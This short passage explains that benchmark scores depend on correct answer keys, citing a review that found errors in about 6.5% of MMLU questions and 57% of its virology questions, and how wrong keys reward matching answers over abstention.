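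Benchmark scores also depend on correct answer keys. A review of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, found errors in about 6.5% of its questions overall and in 57% of its virology questions. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the same wrong answer gets full credit, while one that abstains does not.
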